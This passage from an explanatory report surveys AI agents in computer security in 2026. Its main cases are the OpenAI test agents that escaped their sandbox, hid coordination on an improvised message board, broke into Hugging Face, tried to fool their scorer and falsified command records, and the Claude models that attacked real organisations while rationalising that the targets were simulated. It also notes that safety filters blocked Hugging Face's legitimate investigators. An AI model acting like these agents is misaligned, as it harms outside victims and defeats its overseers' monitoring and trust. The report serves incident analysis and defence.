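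VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, gave a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It examined Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings, and counted 217 marked as fixed out of 37,966. Since September the ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, although Anthropic said that 94.2 percent of its checked findings were real. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's figure covers findings that reviewers had assessed, while VulnCheck says that the tool behind the curl reports leaves that assessment to maintainers. A finding can also be a real mistake that no attacker could use.

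The ledger omits some of what the project achieved. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Glasswing had led to only 217 repairs, but Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 629 patches in open-source projects a week before VulnCheck's count. VulnCheck also noted that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 flaws from Anthropic in the public catalogue. That could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders had found them first.

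Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputed the widespread belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without seeing the details. Anthropic could reply that it was following the usual rule of keeping unrepaired flaws secret. The objection still has force, because even in November outsiders could examine only 19 percent of the findings in the ledger, and the company that publishes the totals also sells the models. Secrecy also carries a risk. In September VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If someone else could find those flaws independently, an attacker might find others that are still waiting in the queue.

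Organisations that repair their own software have moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. They did not have to persuade a volunteer that a flaw was real, agree on a disclosure date or wait for a release. Anthropic later said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to reporting and repairing them and getting the patches to users.

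The public catalogue of flaws has also come under strain. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, has given each known flaw a number so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. The US government pays for the list, and in April 2025 it extended the contract only when funding was about to run out. NIST, which adds details such as severity, had been struggling with a backlog since early 2024. The catalogue gained about 48,000 entries in 2025. VulnCheck estimates that Anthropic's 442 made up roughly 0.5 percent of the entries published in 2026, which implies a total of 80,000 to 100,000 by early November. Glasswing therefore accounts for very little of the increase, and most of what its partners have found may never appear in the catalogue.

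### The race between patch and attack

A patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, because they can compare the program before and after the repair. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that software could do much of this work, and produced attacks from five Microsoft patches within minutes. With open-source programs, the repair is public, sometimes weeks before the project announces that it fixed a security flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found in 2006 that attacks rose suddenly when a maker patched a previously secret flaw.

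Coordinated disclosure therefore protects people only if they get the patch before attackers use it to work out the flaw. The security company Mandiant studied 138 flaws that attackers first used in 2023, and in 97 cases the attacks began before a patch existed. Attackers used 12 of the other 41 within a week of the patch and 23 within a month. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, and attackers had used about 29 percent of them by the day the flaws entered the public catalogue. Both counts leave out the far larger number of flaws that nobody attacks.

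Owners are slower to repair flaws. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches covered flaws in equipment that connects an organisation to the internet, such as firewalls, which attackers often target. Organisations fully repaired only about 54 percent of these flaws over the year, and took a median of 32 days. These measurements predate Glasswing, and Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make turning a flaw into an attack much quicker and cheaper. The same models help makers write patches, but serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found still took two weeks on average to patch, and owners then had to install the repairs.

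By custom, the full details of a flaw are published about 45 days after its patch. The Slapper worm appeared about that long after the OpenSSL patch in 2002, when nearly 60 percent of servers were still vulnerable. The delay still hinders attackers who need someone else to explain a flaw to them, but fewer attackers need that help when an AI model can read the patch. Anthropic has advised organisations to spend less time testing patches before they install them. Doing so would have spared the US Navy much of its trouble with Welchia, but it would also have put OpenSSL's faulty first patch on more servers.

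## AI agents on the open network, 2024 to 2026

A model that can turn a patch into an attack can also carry out the attack if someone connects it to tools and lets it work as an agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it without knowing whose software was responsible.

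### How an agent differs from a worm

A worm repeats the steps its author wrote. Every copy of Slammer worked the same way, so people who had analyzed one knew what to expect from the rest. An AI agent works toward a goal and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If a system's owner closes one way in, the agent can look for another, and two agents with the same task may use quite different methods.

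An agent's language model receives its operator's instructions as text, along with web pages, emails and other people's files, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. In 2024 Stav Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with "Morris II", which they tested only in a laboratory. It was a passage in an email that made AI email assistants copy it into the messages they sent, spreading it to other assistants.

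An AI agent acts with the access its user has given it. People who played the game ANIMAL in 1975 unknowingly gave it their permissions, but the game could only copy itself. An agent with someone's password can do anything the password allows, and the computer it logs in to treats the login as an ordinary one.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure everything the models could do. It meant each agent to work alone in a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet access.

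In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents for it on an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By late May a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using this improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were leaving messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

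The agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route to the internet that they knew about and reported the flaw to the service's maker. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant, although colleagues had come across it twice. Testing resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

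Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings. OpenAI largely agrees, and accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led it to act sooner.

The dates below come from OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that tests AI models.

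| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Notices that an intruder has entered its servers, and shuts it out | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
| 16 | Announces the break-in | Learns of it from the announcement |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about its own research network and sees no connection |
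| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and makes the connection |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the pattern among them revealed the intruder. It shut the agents out about two days after they first took data from its servers. The attack happened on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

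To work out what had happened, the staff used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They started with commercial models, but the safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. They concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack and told the police, but they could not say which model it used or who was running it.

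OpenAI found out almost by chance when, on 20 July, its investigators came across Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had stored files. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them because its own intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up OpenAI's name for its package server. Neither company had the full answer until they compared notes. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, gives the same account of the discovery.

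OpenAI (2026) identified its models as the attackers on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a think tank's commentary, wrongly says that the truth emerged "weeks later during a conference talk". The new disclosure in that talk, on 5 August, was the message board, according to Fortune (2026). FAI's underlying complaint still holds, because Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only when OpenAI got in touch.

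The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the test was easy because OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. In July, the monitors were not running on these evaluations.

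### What the agents were after

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through messages and transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR found that roughly 1,200 of them had used the new message board, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined quickly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood researcher's summary, attributes about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sold to customers. Most of the rest came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

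OpenAI's first explanation, in July, was that the models had wanted the solutions to the test. According to METR, however, many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved with the flaw they had to exploit. Within hours they had discovered how to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the public paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained a flag. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and went into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had without attacking Hugging Face.

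OpenAI's figures support the part about impossible tasks. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, also saw little malice. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

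Some agents took orders from the board. One of them noted that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission to continue. Others read the same board, described the attack as unethical and refused to take part. Earlier outbreaks have no precedent for this, because a worm cannot refuse or be persuaded. The episode is also the best evidence from outside a laboratory that text an agent happens to read can change what it does.

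METR's message counts are more reliable than its account of motives, which it had to infer from what the models wrote about their own reasoning. In about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had also falsified the record to show a command other than the one it ran. The falsifications METR found were small tests meant to fool the scorer, but it could not rule out better ones it had missed.

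The investigation was also limited almost entirely to the week of 7 to 13 July. The investigators could not question the research model, and because there was so much material, they left most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text says so. METR also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

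### Anthropic looks through its own records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three among 141,006 test runs. Its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so they did not have to escape from anything. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

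In the most serious break-in, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, the model at some point identified the company as real but did not stop. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so it was online. One of them belonged to a security company that checks such packages, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, determined that the company was not part of the exercise, and stopped.

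Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it retracted much of that judgement, having relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points with altered evidence, and found that stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to the model's behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Other copies of the same model, shown the same evidence without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued in most repetitions.

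This is a reason to be cautious about METR's findings too, since they rely on the same kind of evidence. It also casts doubt on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

The September assessment covers a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic's first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempts at concealment, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, that model did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment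 was simulated, so the figures may be a poor guide to how they would treat real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

All of these incidents happened during hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, so they are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

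### Would an AI worm be worse?

The agents in these incidents did not copy themselves, but in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that used a freely available language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines. The model ran on computers the worm had taken over, so no AI company could have cut it off. The worm also exploited three flaws published after the model's training had ended, by reading the public warnings about them.

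The researchers had put common flaws on every machine, left out anything that would have helped the worm hide, and built in limits on its spread. Their claim that it exploited 73.8 percent of the network seems to be a mistake, since 23.1 machines out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure is the number of machines exploited as a share of the flaws found. The worm was also much slower than Slammer, which doubled in seconds. It grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, which takes a little over four doublings, or an average of one every 38 hours, though the first ones were probably faster.

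Guan and colleagues argue that repairing a fixed set of flaws was enough to stop earlier worms but will not stop one that can devise new attacks. They exaggerate the contrast. Sites that patched sendmail in 1988 were reinfected by the Morris worm, and Conficker and NotPetya both used passwords to get into fully patched computers. But each of those worms used only a few methods, and people could counter them all once they knew what they were. OpenAI's experience in July supports the claim about new attacks. On 5 and 6 July it blocked the route it knew about, and by 8 July its agents had found another.

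Marcus Hutchins, who activated WannaCry's kill switch, thinks that people greatly overestimate what AI adds to attacks. On his site MalwareTech, he points out that attacks have run without human help since the Morris worm, and that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. Some automated attacks exploited trust very well without AI. Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million systems when the authorities took it down in 2021, searched its victims' mail for unanswered conversations and replied in their name. Hutchins writes that criminals buy whatever works, and that most have had no reason to switch to AI. In Expel's *AI malware*, he adds that they could already buy programs that rewrite their own code. He believes that well-known defences, none of which needs AI, stop even the fastest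 attacks.

In *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, the security blogger flyingpenguin agrees with Hutchins about the defences but disputes his evidence. The blogger objects that outsiders cannot check what Hutchins saw in his years of studying criminals, and that he left out an inconvenient case. In June, researchers had published the full logs of an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI models to break into at least 14 companies. One case does not show that criminals in general have taken up AI, but it does show that someone with little skill can already use it to break into many companies.

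The two sides are partly talking about different things. Hutchins is right about speed so far, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days and the company's staff stopped it. His case is also strong for defences that work whatever the flaw, such as dividing a network into separate parts and withdrawing stolen passwords. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists these among the measures that would still block the worm that Guan and colleagues built, and OpenAI considers such basics as important as ever. Patching, however, protects only against flaws that somebody has already found. Hutchins's claim that nobody needs AI for defence is harder to accept after July, when Hugging Face relied on AI to notice the attack and reconstruct it. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, who works at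 the same university as Guan but took no part in the study, says that the abilities that let a worm find flaws can also help people fix them.

Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI use a risk model to examine what stops people from releasing another NotPetya. They conclude that the main obstacle is the lack of what they call elite exploits, which work against widely used software, spread without anyone clicking on anything, and give the attacker extensive control of the machine. They consider the rest of the work much easier, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. The flaws that OpenAI's agents found probably fall short of the standard for elite exploits, since they were in one company's servers and in a package service that organisations mostly run internally.

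Between July 2025 and January 2026, 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) answered each round of a survey. They considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the model. Compared with a world in which AI improved no further, this scenario roughly tripled the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

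These figures are only a rough guide because the sample was small and the respondents had already read a draft of the authors' analysis, so their agreement with it is not independent. The answers also depend on AI reaching that level, which the median expert expected in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. The survey predates Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. When they wrote, nobody outside a vetted group could use a Mythos model without strong safeguards, so they did not think AI had reached that level. They could not rule out that a downloadable model of the same strength would reach it.

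Respondents expected that giving vetted defenders such a model four months before everyone else would reduce the danger. They disagreed about how much, and several doubted that four months was enough. Repairs under Project Glasswing have been slow, which supports their doubts.

### The four assumptions again

Of the four beliefs behind the early network, the belief that machines can vouch for people has come back most clearly. Many of OpenAI's research programs shared a single credential for the package service, so the credential could not show which agent was using it. Hugging Face accepted credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet, and on 10 July one agent found 14 of them in a single public dataset. The security company that installed Claude's package seems to have treated anything from the public registry as safe. These systems let in any program with the right string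 of characters, much as a trusted host in the 1980s let in anyone using the right machine. The agent that obeyed "GO" made the same mistake about another agent, since it could not know whether whoever wrote the message had any authority.

The victims also did not know who was using their systems. Berkeley's managers in the 1980s could look up a user's telephone number, but no directory lists the people responsible for AI agents. Those responsible became known in July because OpenAI and Anthropic had kept detailed records and chose to publish what they found.

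Some procedures still depend on misuse moving at human speed, although since Slammer hardly anyone in computer security would say that it does. In June a person at OpenAI looked at an alert and let the run continue. The greater change may be in how many targets an attacker can reach. Stoll's intruder tried about 450 computers in ten months. The Claude research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets in a single run, and Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The comparison is loose because scanning a target takes less effort than trying to log in to it, but no human intruder could keep up that pace by hand. OpenAI concludes that defenders should stop counting on the limited attention of human attackers.

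Owners, even well-resourced ones, are still slow to repair their machines. On 19 July, agents gained more control over OpenAI's research network through a published flaw that the company had not yet patched. Anthropic's models got into real organisations with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and using services that required no password, much as intruders had done in 1986.

### How far the Morris worm is a guide

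Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, called the attack on Hugging Face the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm, as FAI reports. Both were accidents, and in both cases investigators could find out who was responsible and ask what they had intended. Both were also discovered through overload. Berkeley noticed the worm when its machines slowed down, and a crash of OpenAI's package service led the company to discover that agents had taken it over. The first people to see something odd at MIT dealt with the symptom and went out for ice cream. Those at OpenAI also dealt with the symptom, then restarted the tests.

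The differences matter more for planning a defence. Morris had written every step the worm took, and he knew within hours that it had gone wrong. Nobody at OpenAI planned the attack on Hugging Face, and the company took nine days to discover that its agents had carried it out. A few programmers could analyse the 1988 worm overnight and know what every copy would do, while the investigators in 2026 had about 1,300 long transcripts, all different, and needed AI to read them. Variety among machines protected most of the network from the Morris worm, but the worm that Guan and colleagues built spread among Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices.

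Morris had no way to stop his worm, but OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the test, because they ran on its own computers. That would not work against a worm that runs its model on hijacked machines.

FAI points out that people who build such a worm on purpose will not announce it or hand over their records. Even companies that want to know what their agents have done may take a long time to find out. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

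## Which responses carry over to AI agents

CERT gave system managers a phone number to call when they saw something strange. When Hugging Face reported an intrusion by AI agents to the police in July 2026, nobody it could call knew whose agents they were. Response teams, disclosure rules, safer defaults and legal liability were all developed for software that did what its author had written. Agents choose their own steps, so each of these remedies suits them less well.

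### Response teams

CERT could not give orders, but it was useful because sites came to trust it and because many of them ran the same software, so one good patch or description of a problem helped them all. With agents, a shared description helps less because their methods vary. Agent incidents also involve a new party, a company whose software has entered other people's computers without anyone at the company intending it. Often only that company has the records to explain what happened.

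In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian networks. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, which is now the government's preferred term.

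| Stage | Practices | OpenAI in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Trained staff and agreed procedures | Many programs shared one credential for the package service |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checks on the monitors themselves | The monitors were not running on these tests |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and keeping evidence<br>6. Stopping unwanted activity | Responders blocked one route to the internet without understanding the message board |
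| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting agents | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new route out a day later |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | OpenAI announced its role the day after it made the connection |

The agencies wrote after the summer's incidents, so the close match says little about how well the practices would work against the next one.

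Much of the agencies' advice is ordinary security. Companies should give an agent only the access its task needs, keep agents from talking to each other except through intended channels, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway. Other advice would have looked odd in 1988, such as expecting agents to find and exploit mistakes often, and looking for places where an agent could copy its own model. The agencies also want ways to cut agents off quickly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

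An event counts as a control incident when an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits without anyone instructing it to. An attacker's orders count as instructions, so if a sentence hidden in an email makes an assistant leak private files, the agencies would class that as an ordinary cyberattack with the agent as its tool. Cases where agents instruct one another are harder to classify. The OpenAI agent that obeyed the word "GO" took its order from another of OpenAI's agents, so its actions still seem to fit the definition.

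A control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company, so OpenAI could have counted the unauthorised internet access that its staff saw in May. NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly in its own announcement, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the announcement might reasonably have left out May's events. The full document also calls for criteria for near-misses, which are events that could easily have become control incidents.

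In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. The summer's events partly support this objection. At least two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusion, and safety filters hindered Hugging Face's investigators. Seven of the ten practices concern what a company does on its own systems. Since all ten are voluntary, a victim cannot use them to demand records.

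The agencies do include coordination with affected parties among the ten, and companies should also open a channel through which outsiders can report a stray agent. Such a channel at OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face, though, until it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. A victim that has not noticed a break-in can learn of it only from the operator, so better monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic also protects victims. Any organisation can already use NIST's general guidance on handling an intrusion, which NIST plans to update, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

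Several organisations do part of what CERT did, but none does all of it. CISA issues warnings. On 30 November it said that agent-based attack tools let intruders hit more organisations faster, without changing their methods or the flaws they exploit (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). METR investigates when a company gives it access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, can now assign CVE numbers to flaws. According to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, this covers only the alliance's own tools so far, but the alliance is working towards coordination for flaws specific to agents. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 that more than 400 people attended, but in November it still listed the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

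Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos gave Zurier a good test for any such body. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it in time to act. The warnings about ILOVEYOU failed that test. Thomas also pointed out that the person who gets the alert may be alone at a small water utility at 2 a.m., wondering what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. He wants the government to pay for monitoring and regional responders that small operators can share.

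It is unclear whether rival companies would share confidential information with an AI response team. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes between sharing information about flaws, responding to an incident as it happens, and reporting it to an authority afterwards. Its members share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But most of the organisations that an agent might break into are not AI developers, so they are not part of the association.

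The companies' responses over the summer were mildly encouraging. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes, and Anthropic started searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement. In both cases, though, one company had already made a public disclosure. To share in confidence, a company would have to tell a competitor before the public knew, which was already difficult within FIRST once commercial teams joined. A company that describes its failures in detail also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Congress addressed this risk in a 2022 law on attacks against critical infrastructure, which prevents the reports that companies must send to CISA from being used as evidence against them.

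*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes mandatory reporting instead. Before releasing a model, a developer would write down why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, even if it caused no harm, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, it would have had to report the discovery in May. But the agency might have struggled to interpret the report. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up.

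### Disclosure

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a maker can fix a reported flaw. AI companies can fix flaws in the ordinary programs around their models, but a model's behaviour is harder to fix. When OpenAI began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2023, it excluded problems with what its models say and do because these problems are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly.

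A flaw like the one in finger sits in particular lines of a program. A programmer changes those lines, checks that the attack no longer works, and gives everyone the same new version. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can point to the ones that make an agent attack a real company. The developer can train the model on examples of better behaviour, change its standing instructions, or add filters and monitors. These measures make the behaviour rarer, but the developer cannot prove that it is gone, because nobody can try every input and the same input may lead to different actions on different runs. In one run of a test, a Claude model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it carried on in most repetitions of the same test.

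OpenAI reduced its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the July test more than a hundredfold by changing the instructions and software around them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly, would leave about seven. That is a great improvement, but no one would consider a software hole closed if the patch only reduced attacks through it a hundredfold.

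It can also take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. It recommends that every system have a containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system in the meantime. Containment can be quick for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the company can withdraw or replace it for all its customers at once. It would not depend on individual administrators, who left a third of OpenSSL servers unrepaired. The developer can't do this with a model that people have downloaded, because they can keep using the old version for as long as they like.

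A flaw in behaviour may also affect several companies' models at once. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of freely available models often worked on commercial models too. Telling one developer in confidence would leave the others exposed. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that finders use a standard report for AI flaws, that companies promise not to sue people who look for them in good faith, and that a central body pass each report to every developer it concerns. A 90-day deadline could still put pressure on those developers, but there might be no fix for users to install when it ran out.

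So far, the public has learned most from companies' reports on their own incidents. These reports have been unusually detailed, but their first versions were not reliable. OpenAI initially said that its agents had wanted the solutions to the test, but METR's investigation complicated that account. The Institute for Security and Technology's August 2026 overview, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, repeated Anthropic's explanation that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because its instructions said it had no internet access. Anthropic retracted much of that explanation the following month, but an outside reader could hardly have caught the mistake in August.

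This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the records themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

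The comparison with bank examiners makes these assessors look more independent than they are. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. Someone who found a software flaw in the 1990s saw much less of the maker's work than these assessors will, but could post the flaw on Bugtraq even if the maker objected. METR has admitted that it edited its July report partly to avoid discouraging other companies. The new agreements reduce that pressure by settling in advance who may cut what, but the company can still decide whether to invite the same people back.

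According to Johnson, critics also ask why the two companies rely on a few little-known nonprofits instead of established incident response firms. Those firms know far more about tracing an intruder through a network. But much of the evidence from July was what the models wrote about their own reasoning, and there was a huge amount of it. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much for people to read. An investigation like July's needs people who understand models as well as people who understand break-ins, and neither group clearly has enough of the other's knowledge.

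### Defaults

Windows users rarely missed the connections that Service Pack 2's firewall blocked. Like Microsoft, the companies that sell agents can choose a setting for all their users. But people use agents because agents can read mail, run programs and change files, so they notice when those abilities are restricted.

When Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in 2025, it asked before editing files or running most commands. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Still, a default that experienced users override this often protects mainly beginners. Some early network users similarly disliked typing a password for a machine they already trusted.

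The most detailed official advice on permissions is *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed's summary, it advises organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and avoid giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and both sides of every connection should prove their identity. The organisation should keep a registry of its agents and their permitted roles, and turn away any agent not in it.

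Separate identities would have shown OpenAI which agents were using the package service, but would have done little to help Hugging Face. The registry resembles the old Arpanet directory, except that each organisation keeps its own, so a victim at another organisation cannot look up an agent in it.

An agent's identity also doesn't show why it is acting. The six agencies describe a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few privileges persuades to do what they could not do themselves. The agent acts under its real identity, and the logs look normal. ANIMAL spread in a similar way when privileged users played it, and better identification would not have stopped it. The agencies therefore also want a person to approve actions that are serious or hard to reverse, and to review any request to delete logs. They recommend several independent monitors that compare an agent's reports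 with the system's own records. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of their commands, which makes that precaution look wise.

Another remedy is to make credentials expire quickly. GitHub shortened the life of npm publishing keys after the Shai-Hulud worm, and the same idea suits agents, which can easily request a new credential for each task. If the credentials that OpenAI's agents found in public data had expired after an hour, most would probably have been useless by the time an agent read them. Quick expiry helps against old credentials left exposed, but much less against an agent that already holds a valid one, because an agent can do a lot in an hour. It took about that long for fifteen systems to install the package that Claude Mythos 5 published.

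Least privilege is the hardest of these measures to apply to agents. A payroll program needs the same files every month, so an administrator can list them. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow does not know in advance what the agent will need to open. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps stopping, and the owner is tempted to loosen them permanently.

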